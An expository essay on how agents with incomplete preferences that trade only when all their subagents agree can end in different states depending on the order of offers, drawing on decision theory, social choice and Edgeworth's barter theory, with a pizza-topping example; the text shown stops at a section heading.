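# Path dependence and order effects in agents that trade only by unanimity

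## Agents that accept only trades every subagent approves

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a complete ranking of outcomes, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or counts them as equal. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can ordinarily represent this ranking. Many decision-makers have no such ranking, and economists call their preferences incomplete. For example, a board whose members each hold a veto may have no joint view on which of two buildings to occupy, and will stay in whichever one it already has. One person choosing between two careers can be stuck in a similar way. An agent that has incomplete preferences and moves only when no part of it objects can end up in different places depending on which offers reach it first. Work on this path dependence comes from economics, decision theory and agent foundations, a younger field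 that studies mathematically what a system needs in order to pursue goals.

### The unanimity rule

A *state* is everything the agent holds or has brought about that any part of the agent cares about. An *offer* is a chance to exchange the present state for another, free of charge. A *subagent* is one member of the composite agent, with its own complete ranking of the states and a veto over trades. Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent accepts a trade only if it leaves no subagent worse off and at least one better off.

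In symbols, let uᵢ be the utility function of subagent i. The agent trades x for y exactly when

uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every subagent i, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for at least one of them.

The same condition defines what the agent as a whole prefers. It is the Pareto improvement from welfare economics, applied to the subagents of a single agent instead of the members of a society. Only each subagent's ranking of the options matters, so doubling one subagent's utilities changes no decision, and the agent never weighs one subagent's gain against another's loss.

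A preference defined this way is always transitive. Suppose the agent prefers y to x and z to y. No subagent loses at either step, so none loses over the two together, and any subagent that gained at the first step is still better off at the end. The agent therefore prefers z to x. However, the preference can be incomplete. If two subagents rank x and y in opposite orders, a move in either direction would harm one of them, so the agent will not trade either state for the other. Such a pair of states is called a *preference gap*.

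The subagents can be different preference relations held by one person. The *Introduction* to economist Michael Mandler's book *Economics without Preferences* (2025) describes an individual who regards several preference relations as reasonable and commits to a ranking only where all of them agree, an example of what Mandler calls "unanimity aggregation". Suppose a unit of one good is worth two units of a second good under one valuation, and half a unit under another. Someone who trades only when both valuations agree will give up a unit of the first good only for two or more units of the second, but will give up no more than half a unit of the second to get a unit of the first. At exchange rates in between, that person doesn't trade. Mandler's *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025) traces the missing marginal valuations of such agents to conflicts of this kind.

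### David, John and the pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use an example in which two people, David and John, must share one pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John both rank sausage first and cheese last. In between, David ranks anchovy highest, then pepperoni, then mushroom, while John ranks pepperoni highest, then mushroom, then anchovy.

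Wentworth and Lorell's veto requires both people to prefer the new topping, which is slightly stricter than the unanimity rule. The difference has no effect here because neither David nor John gives any two toppings the same number, so a trade that leaves neither worse off leaves both better off.

Five toppings make ten pairs, and the two agree about eight of them. Everything beats cheese, sausage beats everything, and pepperoni beats mushroom. That leaves two preference gaps:

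- mushroom and anchovy, where John vetoes the move to anchovy and David vetoes the move back;
- pepperoni and anchovy, where again John vetoes the move to anchovy and David vetoes the move back.

The problem comes entirely from anchovy. John will accept it only in exchange for cheese, and once the pair have it, David will give it up only for sausage.

### Why a gap is not a tie

An agent is *indifferent* between two states when it ranks them as equal, and it will then trade either one for the other. An agent with a preference gap between two states refuses both trades. People confuse indifference with a preference gap because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither state.

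Any improvement to one of two options ends indifference between them, but a preference gap can persist even after a large improvement. If the agent were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, it would prefer anything better than mushroom to anchovy. David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the agent still won't trade anchovy for pepperoni, so it has a gap between mushroom and anchovy.

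Wentworth and Lorell show that a single utility function cannot represent these preferences by treating each gap as a tie and giving both states the same utility. The agent has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so all three would need the same utility. But the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The same contradiction arises whenever an agent prefers some state B to some state A and has no preference between a third state C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with such a triple "strongly incomplete".

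Without such a triple, the shortcut works as a way to represent the agent's strict preferences. The proof groups states that have no preference between them into sets, then shows that the sets fall into a single order, so each set can be given its own number. If pepperoni is taken off the menu, for instance, the only pair left with no preference between them is mushroom and anchovy. Both beat cheese and lose to sausage, so utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom and anchovy, and 2 for sausage reproduce every strict preference the agent has. But they don't capture what the toppings are worth to the two people. John is still better off with mushroom and David with anchovy, so each will still veto a switch between the two that leaves him worse off.

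Mandler first published a test in 2009 that distinguishes indifference from incomplete preference by their consequences in trade, and restates it in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025). Two options are indifferent when exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same options are worse. Equivalently, swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into one that takes the agent from a better option to a worse one. If swapping two unranked options can do this, the agent's preference between them is incomplete.

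On the full menu, pepperoni and sausage both beat mushroom, but only sausage beats anchovy, so mushroom and anchovy fail the test for indifference. If the agent starts with pepperoni and swaps freely between options it doesn't rank, it can move first to anchovy and then to mushroom. David goes from 2 to 3 to 1, and John from 3 to 1 to 2. Both finish one point below where they began, though the agent as a whole ranked neither swap as a loss. John's veto prevents this by blocking the first swap. Mandler makes the same point with bundles of goods, and interprets sticking with the status quo as a sensible protection against such sequences.

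Mandler's test gives a different result on the shorter menu. Without pepperoni, only sausage ranks above mushroom and anchovy and only cheese ranks below them, so the test classes the pair as indifferent. That is correct in his sense, because swapping between the two can never leave the agent with something it ranks below its starting point. John still loses a point whenever mushroom becomes anchovy, but the test uses the preferences of the whole agent, which don't reflect one subagent's loss when another gains. The test and Wentworth and Lorell's triple pick out the same cases. An unranked pair fails to count as indifferent exactly when some third state ranks above or below one of the two and is unranked against the other. The term "preference gap" is broader and also covers the pair on the shorter menu, because a veto blocks the trade there too.

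Mandler argues that once a theory allows incomplete preferences, unranked pairs are common and indifference is very rare. Two bundles of goods are exactly equally good only by coincidence, and adding a little of any good to one of them breaks the tie, whereas unranked bundles typically stay unranked when both change slightly. He thinks this explains why two people choosing a film so often tell each other that they don't mind. On the classical account, they would have to be indifferent, but that should almost never happen, so it's more likely that they can't rank the films.

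### Which preferences a committee can represent

Every unanimity committee has a transitive preference with no cycles. Wentworth and Lorell recall that Wentworth argued for the more surprising converse in 2019, that a system with incomplete preferences can be described as a committee of utility-maximising subagents if nobody can exploit it. For a finite set of states, the claim is that any acyclic preference matches the decisions of some committee in which every member has a veto.

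"Preference" has to include chains here. An agent that would trade x for y and y for z, but refuses to trade x for z directly, has no cycle in its preferences, but no committee of subagents with vetoes can behave like it, because unanimity is transitive. With chains included, the subagents can be built from complete rankings of the states. For any gap between x and y, adding a preference for y over x cannot create a cycle, since that would need a chain of existing preferences leading from y up to x, and then the pair would not have been a gap. By a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, the resulting preferences can be extended to a complete ranking of all the states. The same steps give a second ranking with x above y. Each ranking becomes a subagent. All the subagents respect the agent's original preferences, and at least two of them disagree about every gap, so the preferences they all share are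 exactly the original ones.

This recipe produces far more subagents than necessary. The minimum number is the *order dimension* of the preference. Aryal (2025) summarises the mathematics in *Coordinate-free utility theory*: every reflexive and transitive preference is the intersection of complete rankings that extend it, and the dimension is the smallest number of rankings required. The pizza preference has dimension two. One subagent would not be enough, since a single complete ranking leaves no gaps, but David and John together produce both gaps.

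Some preferences require more than two subagents. Imagine an agent that will change its pizza only for one that keeps every topping it already has and adds at least one. If there are three possible toppings, three subagents who each care about a different topping will behave this way, but no two subagents can. The agent has a gap between a mushroom pizza and one with pepperoni and anchovy, so some subagent must rank plain mushroom above that combination. For the same reason, some subagent must rank plain pepperoni above mushroom with anchovy, and some subagent must rank plain anchovy above mushroom with pepperoni. No subagent can hold two of these rankings. A subagent that held the first two would rank mushroom above pepperoni with anchovy, pepperoni with anchovy at least as high as plain pepperoni, plain pepperoni above mushroom with anchovy, and mushroom with anchovy at least as high as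 plain mushroom. It would therefore rank mushroom above itself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to longer menus, so with ten toppings the agent needs ten subagents.

With infinitely many states, an agent with incomplete preferences can still usually be modeled as a committee of subagents, but the committee may need infinitely many members. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that the conditions for representing an incomplete preference by a set of utility functions are surprisingly weak, except when the set has to be finite.

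None of this proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences has subagents inside it. The pizza preferences allow three complete rankings, because anchovy can go below mushroom, above pepperoni or between the two. John has the first and David the second. If a third person with the remaining ranking joined them, the committee would make the same decisions, so an observer who saw only the trades could not tell whether two people were voting or three. At the opposite extreme from order dimension, Aryal studies the set of all utility functions compatible with a preference. When there are finitely many alternatives, unanimity across that whole set also gives back the original preference. There may also be no subagents at all. Besides deriving incompleteness from conflicting utility functions, Mandler presents a model that starts directly from the agent's unwillingness to trade at the margin,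 with no competing valuations behind it. The committee correctly describes how the agent behaves, but other evidence would be needed to establish whether it also describes how the agent is built.

### Open offers, specific swaps and myopic choice

The unanimity rule determines whether the agent accepts a given offer, but not which offer it takes when two acceptable ones arrive at once. For example, an agent holding cheese would accept either mushroom or anchovy, and the two people's rankings don't determine which it takes. The model avoids this problem by having offers arrive one at a time.

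Offers come in two forms. An *open offer* is an offer to replace whatever the agent holds with a named state. Wentworth and Lorell use these in their main example, where David and John get some number of chances, say three, to exchange their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. A *specific swap* is an offer to exchange one named state for another, such as pepperoni for sausage, and only an agent that holds the first can accept it.

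A trade that leaves every subagent worse off can be worth accepting if it makes a better trade possible later. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a neighbourhood full of vegetarians who are eager to trade away sausage pizza for mushroom. If David and John hold pepperoni, they would benefit from swapping it for mushroom, even though each loses a point, because they can then trade the mushroom for sausage. Whether they recognise this depends on how far ahead they look. A *myopic* subagent compares each offer only with the present state and ignores later offers. If David and John are myopic, they refuse the mushroom and keep their pepperoni, so they can't trade for the vegetarians' sausage.

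An agent still needs to look ahead when offers stay open. Every open offer is available whatever the agent holds, but its current holding affects which offers it will accept. An agent holding cheese would trade it for anchovy, but would refuse anchovy once it had traded the cheese for mushroom. A myopic agent ignores this effect when it decides whether to accept the mushroom. Later sections assume myopic choice unless they state otherwise.

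## How the order of offers decides the final state

Suppose David and John hold a cheese pizza and the kitchen has run out of sausage. A waiter makes them one open offer for each of mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. He can make the three offers in six different orders.

| Order of offers | Response | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | accept, accept, refuse | pepperoni |
| mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | accept, refuse, accept | pepperoni |
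| pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | accept, refuse, refuse | pepperoni |
| pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | accept, refuse, refuse | pepperoni |
| anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | accept, refuse, refuse | anchovy |
| anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | accept, refuse, refuse | anchovy |

Four of the six possible orders of offers end in pepperoni, and the other two end in anchovy. The pair always accept the first offer, because both prefer any of the three toppings to cheese. If the first offer is anchovy, David vetoes the other two, so the pair keep anchovy. If it is mushroom or pepperoni, John vetoes anchovy, and the pair finish with pepperoni.

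Mushroom is never the final state, but offering it makes pepperoni a more likely one. Without mushroom, there would be only two orders of offers, one ending in pepperoni and the other in anchovy. With it, a random order ends in pepperoni two times out of three, because a pair holding mushroom will refuse anchovy but still accept pepperoni.

Once sausage returns, the waiter can make the four offers in 24 orders, and all of them end in sausage. Both people rank it first, so they accept it whenever it comes and refuse everything afterwards. They still have the same two preference gaps, and the order still affects which pizzas they hold along the way. So even with preference gaps, the final state depends on the order only if the agent can reach more than one undominated state.

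### Why no option on offer beats the final state

With open offers, a myopic agent with transitive preferences always ends in a state that is undominated among the options on offer, as long as each comes up at least once. This holds for any number of subagents and options.

The agent accepts only improvements, so by transitivity its final state f is either the same as or better than every state it held earlier. Suppose that some option y on the menu beats f. The agent cannot have accepted y, because then f would be y or something better. So it must have refused y while holding some earlier state x. Since f is either x or better than x, y also beats x. The agent would then have accepted y, which contradicts the refusal.

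The same reasoning shows that a refusal is permanent. If David and John refuse anchovy while holding mushroom, they will also refuse it after trading mushroom for pepperoni, because anything that beats pepperoni beats mushroom too. Repeating the same offers therefore changes nothing, and a pair who finished the first round with anchovy will keep it.

### Which final states are possible

The possible final states are exactly the undominated options that the agent prefers to its starting state. If the agent prefers no option to its starting state, it stays there whatever the order of offers.

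No other final state is possible, because the agent always ends in an undominated state, and any state it trades for must be better than the one it started with. Every state on this list is possible, because any undominated option that beats the starting state can be offered first. The agent accepts it and then refuses every later offer, since nothing on the menu beats it. This gives some power to whoever arranges the offers. An option doesn't always have to come first, since pepperoni can also be the final state if it is offered second or third and mushroom is offered first.

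The final state depends on the starting state as well as the menu. The pair can end with pepperoni or anchovy if they start with cheese, but only with pepperoni if they start with mushroom. If they start with anchovy, they stay there. Each accepted trade creates a new starting state, and the set of possible final states can shrink but never grow.

Leaving exact ties aside, the order therefore makes no difference when one of the options that the agent prefers to its starting state beats all the others. On a finite menu, it always makes a difference otherwise. Because the preference has no cycles, moving from any dominated option to one that beats it, and repeating this, must eventually lead to an undominated option. If only one option is undominated, it beats all the others, as sausage does. So if no option beats all the others, at least two are undominated, and the order decides which final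 state the agent reaches. At the other extreme, if ten options all beat the starting state and there is a gap between every pair, any of the ten can be the final state, and the agent always keeps the first one it is offered.

### Specific swaps can leave the agent with a dominated state

None of this applies to specific swaps. Suppose David and John hold cheese, and the waiter first offers to exchange mushroom for pepperoni, then cheese for mushroom. They cannot accept the first swap because they have no mushroom. They accept the second and finish with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. In the reverse order, the same swaps would have taken them from cheese to mushroom to pepperoni.

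The proof for open offers fails here because it relies on every missed offer being a refusal. The pair pass up an open offer of pepperoni only if pepperoni does not beat what they hold, but they may miss a specific swap because they don't hold the pizza it requires. Repeating the two swaps would fix this example, but repetition doesn't always help. If the waiter will give sausage only in exchange for mushroom, and the pair have already traded their cheese for anchovy, they will never get the sausage because David will veto any swap to mushroom.

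### Temporary changes with lasting effects

An agent shows *hysteresis* when a temporary change in circumstances leaves its state changed after the circumstances return to normal. Suppose David and John hold anchovy, with sausage still off the menu. The restaurant then withdraws anchovy because of a shortage, and the pair fall back to cheese. The waiter offers pepperoni, and they accept. When the shortage ends and the waiter offers anchovy again, John vetoes it. The menu and both people's tastes are the same as before the shortage, but David has lost a point and John has gained two.

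David's veto did not protect him, because it applies only to trades and the withdrawal of anchovy wasn't one. He could have vetoed the pepperoni and waited for anchovy to return, but a myopic David compares pepperoni only with the cheese he has now.

Some shortages have no lasting effect. If the pair lose pepperoni and take mushroom in the meantime, they will switch back when pepperoni returns. If they take anchovy instead, David will block the switch. On the full menu, a temporary shortage of sausage never has a lasting effect, because the pair will give up any other pizza for sausage. This kind of hysteresis has the same source as order dependence. The shortage sends the agent back to an earlier state, from which it can reach more than one undominated state, and a new sequence of offers then takes it to a different one.

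A temporary change of taste can have the same effect even if nobody takes anything away. If the pair hold pepperoni and John briefly comes to prefer anchovy, both agree to switch. When John's old tastes return, he wants the pepperoni back, but David vetoes it.

### What choices from a list reveal

Economists have studied nearly the same procedure as a way of choosing from a list. In *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2019) considers a decision-maker who compares each candidate on a list, in order, with the current choice and keeps the current choice if the two are incomparable. In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) presents it as a general model of sequential choice. Incomparable options correspond to a preference gap, and the first item on the list corresponds to the first pizza that David and John accept in place of cheese.

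Mu mainly asks what an observer can learn from the choices. The papers characterise all the choice patterns the procedure can produce, and the 2021 version also characterises all the preferences that could explain a given pattern.

An observer who can present every pair of options in both orders can tell which pairs the agent has a preference between. If the agent ends with pepperoni whether it comes before or after mushroom, it prefers pepperoni. If it keeps whichever of mushroom and anchovy comes first, it prefers neither. When the observer sees only one order, a switch to the later option still shows a preference for it, but an agent that keeps the earlier option may either prefer it or have a gap between the two.

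How much this matters depends on the order in which the toppings are listed. Suppose an observer always lists them as pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, sometimes leaving one out. David and John keep the first item every time. One person who ranked pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy would make the same choices, so the observer has no evidence of a gap. A single complete ranking also explains every choice in four of the other five orders.

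The exception is mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni. In that order, the pair keep mushroom when offered anchovy, keep anchovy when offered pepperoni, and give up mushroom for pepperoni. If every choice revealed a preference, these preferences would form a cycle, so no complete ranking can explain the choices. A transitive preference can explain them only if it leaves anchovy unranked against both other toppings. The switch shows that the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they also preferred mushroom to anchovy, they would prefer pepperoni to anchovy and would have given up anchovy for pepperoni. If they preferred anchovy to pepperoni, they would prefer anchovy to mushroom and would have given up mushroom for anchovy. This one order is therefore enough to identify the pair's whole preference over the three toppings, without the observer offering any two toppings in reverse order.

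### Unanimity compared with other rules for lists

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study a much broader class of decision-makers, who may use any rule that selects one item from every list. Under one such rule, "successive choice", the decision-maker stores the first item and replaces the stored item whenever a later one "rejects" it. David and John follow a successive choice rule in which a later topping rejects the stored one exactly when they both prefer the later one. Güney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, also studies a decision-maker who compares the current survivor with the next item.

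A quite different agent could follow the same rule. In a version that Rubinstein and Salant describe, the decision-maker has a single utility function u but gives the stored item y a bonus s(y), which is never negative. A new item x replaces y only if

u(x) > u(y) + s(y).

This agent can reproduce every decision David and John make on the full menu. It does so if cheese has a utility of 0, mushroom and anchovy 1, pepperoni 2 and sausage 3, and the bonus is 1.5 for anchovy and 0.5 for everything else. Pepperoni replaces mushroom because its utility of 2 is more than mushroom's 1.5 with the bonus, but it doesn't replace anchovy, which has 2.5 with the bonus. The same decisions could therefore come from two people with vetoes or from one person who is unusually attached to anchovy once it is the current choice.

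An agent with bonuses cannot imitate every committee, though. Suppose that mushroom and anchovy pizzas each come in two sizes. John and David both prefer a large pizza to a small one with the same topping, but John prefers any mushroom pizza to any anchovy pizza and David prefers the reverse. The pair will trade up in size but never change topping. For an agent with bonuses to behave this way, large mushroom would need a higher utility than small mushroom plus its bonus. That sum would have to be at least the utility of large anchovy, or the agent would trade small mushroom for large anchovy. Large mushroom would therefore need a higher utility than large anchovy, but the same argument with the toppings reversed requires the opposite.

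Rubinstein and Salant's main result concerns a condition they call partition independence. It requires that dividing a list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that this is equivalent to a simpler requirement, that deleting an unchosen item never changes the choice. They also show that a rule satisfies the condition only if the decision-maker has a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and settles each set of tied options by always taking the first or always taking the last.

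David and John violate this condition. From the list mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, they choose pepperoni. If mushroom is missing, they choose anchovy.

Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy form the kind of triple that makes preferences strongly incomplete in *Why Not Subagents?*, and any such triple produces the same violation. If the agent's preferences contain no such triple, its options fall into ranked groups and it chooses the first item from the best group available, which is one of the rules Rubinstein and Salant's theorem allows. For example, if the menu is only cheese, mushroom and anchovy, order breaks the tie between mushroom and anchovy in favor of whichever comes first, and cheese makes no difference. When pepperoni is available, mushroom can affect whether the pair end with pepperoni or anchovy, even though they never end with mushroom.

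Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule satisfies partition independence exactly when, however the order is randomized, removing options never lowers the probability of choosing any that remain. When all orders are equally likely, removing mushroom lowers the probability that David and John choose pepperoni from two-thirds to one-half.

Some evidence suggests that people who choose in this way favour what they already have. In an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson, reported by Rubinstein and Salant, participants chose between two products, then saw eight more one at a time and decided each time whether to switch. Among those who went on to buy, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second, compared with 10% each if all ten had sold equally. This fits a tendency to keep the current option, but it doesn't show whether participants found the products hard to compare or were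 attached to their choice for some other reason. Order can also favour later options. In several contests, including figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest, late performers have had an advantage because judges tend to award more points as the event goes on.

### Path independence

Rubinstein and Salant's condition resembles an older one for choices from sets. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several axiomatic accounts of what he called path independence. Let C(X) be the set of options chosen from a menu X, which may contain more than one option. The choice rule C is *path independent* if, for any two menus X and Y,

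C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ C(Y)).

Choosing from the whole menu at once gives the same result as first narrowing down each part of the menu and then choosing from what is left.

The rule that selects all the undominated options from a finite menu satisfies this condition. If an option is undominated in the combined menu, it is also undominated in its own part, so it survives both rounds. Conversely, suppose that some option y in the combined menu beats option x. Either y survives the first round, or some survivor z beats y and therefore, by transitivity, also beats x. In either case, a first-round survivor beats x, so x cannot survive the second round.

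The single pizza that David and John end up with does not satisfy the condition. When the toppings are offered in the order mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, they choose pepperoni from the whole menu. But suppose the menu is split into two parts, with mushroom in one and anchovy and pepperoni in the other, and the order stays the same. They keep anchovy from the second part, then keep mushroom when choosing between mushroom and anchovy. They end up with mushroom, which both of them rank below pepperoni. This does not conflict with the earlier proof, because nobody offers them pepperoni once they hold mushroom.

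Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *Choice by sequential procedures*, prove a related result about decision-makers who compare options two at a time and discard the loser. The choices fit every possible order of comparison only if they come from a complete ranking. Under David and John's fixed list, mushroom beats anchovy, anchovy beats pepperoni and pepperoni beats mushroom. Pepperoni wins if they compare mushroom and anchovy first, mushroom wins if they start with anchovy and pepperoni, and anchovy wins if they start with mushroom and pepperoni.

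Order affects the pair's final pizza because they can hold only one at a time and they judge each offer against that one. Suppose they could instead keep a shortlist, adding each new topping unless something on the list beats it and removing any topping that the new one beats. If mushroom and anchovy were offered first, the list would contain both. Pepperoni would then replace mushroom, leaving pepperoni and anchovy. Every other order would produce the same list, which is the undominated set. The pair would still need some way other than unanimity to choose between pepperoni and anchovy.

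Path independence can also be split into two simpler conditions, property α and the outcast condition. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) restates Hervé Moulin's result that the two together are equivalent to path independence. Property α requires an option chosen from a menu to remain chosen when other options are removed. The outcast condition requires the chosen set to stay the same when only unchosen options are removed. With the list in the order mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni, removing mushroom changes the pair's single choice from pepperoni to anchovy, which violates both conditions.

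Even the undominated set can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which economists usually expect rational choice to satisfy. The axiom requires that if a decision-maker chooses x from a menu containing y, it must also choose x from any menu that contains both and from which it chooses y. Mushroom and anchovy are both undominated when they are the only toppings available. When pepperoni is added, anchovy remains undominated but mushroom does not, which violates the axiom. Rubinstein and Salant show that if a rule for choosing from lists satisfies partition independence, the set of options it chooses under at least one order always satisfies the axiom.

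*Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) presents a theorem of Aizerman and Malishevski that a rule is path independent exactly when it can be generated by a collection of complete rankings, each contributing its favourite from the menu. On the menu without sausage, the two undominated toppings are David's favourite, anchovy, and John's, pepperoni. However, the rankings in the theorem need not belong to actual subagents. Suppose the restaurant adds onion, which David ranks between pepperoni and anchovy and John ranks between anchovy and mushroom. Onion is undominated, and the pair will end with it if it is offered first, but it is neither person's favourite. The collection then needs a third ranking with onion at the top, although the committee still has only two members.

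These conditions matter in labour markets and school admissions, where employers and schools choose from a changing pool of applicants. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) point out that if a firm's choice rule is not path independent, the contracts it selects can depend on the order in which it reviews them. The firm may regret rejecting some offers, and its rule is open to favouritism and other manipulation. Alva and Doğan explain that deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for matching students to schools, relies on rejections being final. David and John never reverse a refusal within one sequence of open offers. With a fixed list, however, they reject pepperoni when the menu is anchovy and pepperoni but choose it when mushroom comes first.

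## Order effects in barter and markets

David and John have to share one pizza, so every trade changes what both of them eat. In barter, each person holds separate goods and can trade them in any quantity, so the state is an *allocation*, a list of how much of each good each person holds. Two people who barter can still follow the unanimity rule, with each person as a subagent who cares only about their own goods, but they have far more possible final states. Without sausage on the menu, David and John could end with one of two toppings, whereas two people who barter can usually stop anywhere along a continuous curve.

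### The contract curve

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, asked where two people will stop trading if both must consent to every change. He reasoned that they can keep trading as long as one gains and the other does not lose, which is the unanimity rule. They stop at a *settlement*, a contract that they would not both agree to change. He called the line of all such points the *contract curve*. It contains the undominated allocations, to use the term from the pizza example.

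To find the curve, compare the rates at which the two people would trade. Suppose Alice would part with a kilogram of rice for anything over half a kilogram of beans, and Bob would pay up to two kilograms. Any rate in between benefits both, so they aren't on the curve. They reach it when their rates are equal. If x and y are a person's holdings of the two goods, the condition is

(∂u_A/∂x) / (∂u_A/∂y) = (∂u_B/∂x) / (∂u_B/∂y),

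with each side evaluated at that person's own holdings. (This assumes that both hold some of each good and that each values a good less, relative to the other good, the more of it they have.)

The economist William Stanley Jevons had already derived this condition and believed that it fixed a single rate of exchange. According to the History of Economic Thought Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, Edgeworth objected that every point on the contract curve satisfies it. Mutual consent gets the two people to the curve, but it doesn't determine where on the curve they stop. Creedy (1979), in *Edgeworth's Contribution to the Theory of Exchange*, quotes Edgeworth's complaint that this indeterminacy encourages "dissimulation and objectionable arts of higgling".

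### Two offers that block each other

Suppose Alice has 8 kilograms of rice and 2 of beans, and Bob has 2 of rice and 8 of beans. Each person's utility is the quantity of rice multiplied by the quantity of beans, so both start at 16. A person with x kilograms of rice and y of beans therefore values a kilogram of rice at y/x kilograms of beans. Because there are 10 kilograms of each good in total, Alice and Bob value rice at the same rate only when Alice has as much rice as beans.

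Alice and Bob can reach the part of the contract curve that runs from 4 kilograms of each good for Alice to 6. Bob gets the whole gain at the lower end, where Alice's utility is still 16, and Alice gets it at the upper end, where Bob has 4 kilograms of each good.

Two offers are possible:

| | Alice's rice and beans | Alice's utility | Bob's rice and beans | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 and 2 | 16 | 2 and 8 | 16 |
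| Alice gives 3.5 rice for 2.5 beans | 4.5 and 4.5 | 20.25 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 30.25 |
| Alice gives 2.5 rice for 3.5 beans | 5.5 and 5.5 | 30.25 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 20.25 |

Both people gain from either offer, so they accept whichever comes first, and that exchange then blocks the other. After the first exchange, Bob would veto a move to the allocation in the last row because he would lose 10 points. Both would also refuse to add the second exchange to the first, because each would fall back to 16 points.

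Smaller trades have the same effect more gradually. If Alice and Bob first swap one kilogram of rice for one of beans, both rise to 21, and Alice can finish with anything from about 4.58 to 5.42 kilograms of each good. If she instead gives 2 kilograms of rice for 1 of beans, she rises to 18 and Bob to 28. She can then finish with only about 4.24 to 4.71 kilograms of each, so an even split of 5 and 5 is no longer possible. As in the pizza example, the range of possible endings shrinks as they trade, here until only one is left.

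### Why competition narrows the range

Edgeworth concluded that contract is indeterminate without competition, fully determinate with perfect competition, and partly determinate in between. His argument relies on *recontracting*, in which people make tentative agreements, can drop them for a better partner, and exchange no goods until nobody wants to switch.

Creedy explains how the range shrinks as exact copies of the original traders join. Suppose two Alices and two Bobs have tentatively agreed on the outcome that is best for the Alices, in which each Alice gets 6 kilograms of each good and each Bob gets 4. The two Bobs can instead deal with only one Alice. Together these three own 12 kilograms of rice and 18 of beans. If they still give her 6 of each, each Bob gets 3 of rice and 6 of beans, which raises his utility from 16 to 18. The Bobs can share a little of this gain with her, so all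 three prefer the new deal.

With one pair of traders, Alice could finish with anything from 4 to 6 of each good. With two pairs, the range narrows to between about 4.70 and 5.30, and with ten pairs to between about 4.95 and 5.05. As the number of pairs grows, everyone's final holding approaches 5 of each good. This is the *competitive equilibrium*, the allocation that results when everyone trades at one price that makes supply equal demand.

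Edgeworth, in *La Théorie mathématique de l'offre et de la demande* (1891), applied this to a dispute about auctions. The writer William Thornton had argued that English auctions, where the price rises, and Dutch auctions, where it falls, lead to different results. Edgeworth agreed that the procedure matters when there are few competitors, but thought that different procedures lead to the same result when there are very many.

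### Uzawa's barter process

Recontracting lets people undo an early agreement, but in ordinary barter they have already handed over the goods. Uzawa (1989), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, contrasts barter with Léon Walras's *tâtonnement*, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand and nobody trades before then. Tâtonnement leads to an equilibrium that depends only on what people held at the start, while the end point of barter also depends on the trades made along the way.

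Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, describes the version that Uzawa named the Edgeworth process. At each moment every good has a price, and people can exchange only goods of equal value at those prices. They trade if and only if some such exchange satisfies the unanimity rule. Meanwhile, the price of a good rises when people want more of it than there is and falls when they want less.

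Uzawa proved that this process converges under certain additional assumptions. Nobody's utility ever falls, and none can rise without limit because the stock of goods is limited. The sum of utilities therefore increases with every trade and must eventually level off. This sum only tracks progress and doesn't affect anyone's decision to trade.

The harder part of the proof concerns prices at which nobody can trade. At a price of 5 kilograms of beans per kilogram of rice, for example, both Alice and Bob would want to sell rice, so they can't trade, although both could gain a great deal at a lower price. A proof has to show that prices will move far enough to make trade possible again. Frank Hahn's proof, as Negishi reports it, assumes that when the same good is the best buy for everyone at current prices, demand for it exceeds supply. This assumption can fail when goods are close substitutes.

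The Edgeworth process always converges to some equilibrium, but no single equilibrium attracts the economy from every starting point. Fisher (1975) distinguishes these two kinds of stability in his lecture *The Stability of General Equilibrium*.

The first price can decide who gains most. If the first price is half a kilogram of beans per kilogram of rice, Alice gives 2 kilograms of rice for 1 of beans, then stops because selling more at that price would make her worse off. Whatever prices follow, she will finish with at most 4.71 kilograms of each good. If the first price is 2 kilograms of beans per kilogram of rice, Bob stops first. Alice then holds 7 kilograms of rice and 4 of beans, and will finish with at least 5.29 of each. These ranges don't overlap, so later price changes can't reverse the advantage. Alice and Bob go straight to 5 kilograms of each good apiece only if the first price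 is one for one.

Bargaining power can also determine the path. Negishi describes an example from Uzawa in which goods move toward the allocation that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, among the allocations that people can afford and that leave nobody worse off. Negishi interprets each person's weight as an index of bargaining power.

Fisher objects that the process assumes trade will happen whenever some group could benefit. The only beneficial trade might be a complicated swap among millions of people, who would have to find one another. He cites an unpublished result by David Schmeidler that if any beneficial trade exists, there is one that involves no more people than there are goods. Fisher doesn't think this removes the difficulty, because economists often count the same good at different dates as different goods.

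### When people trade only in pairs

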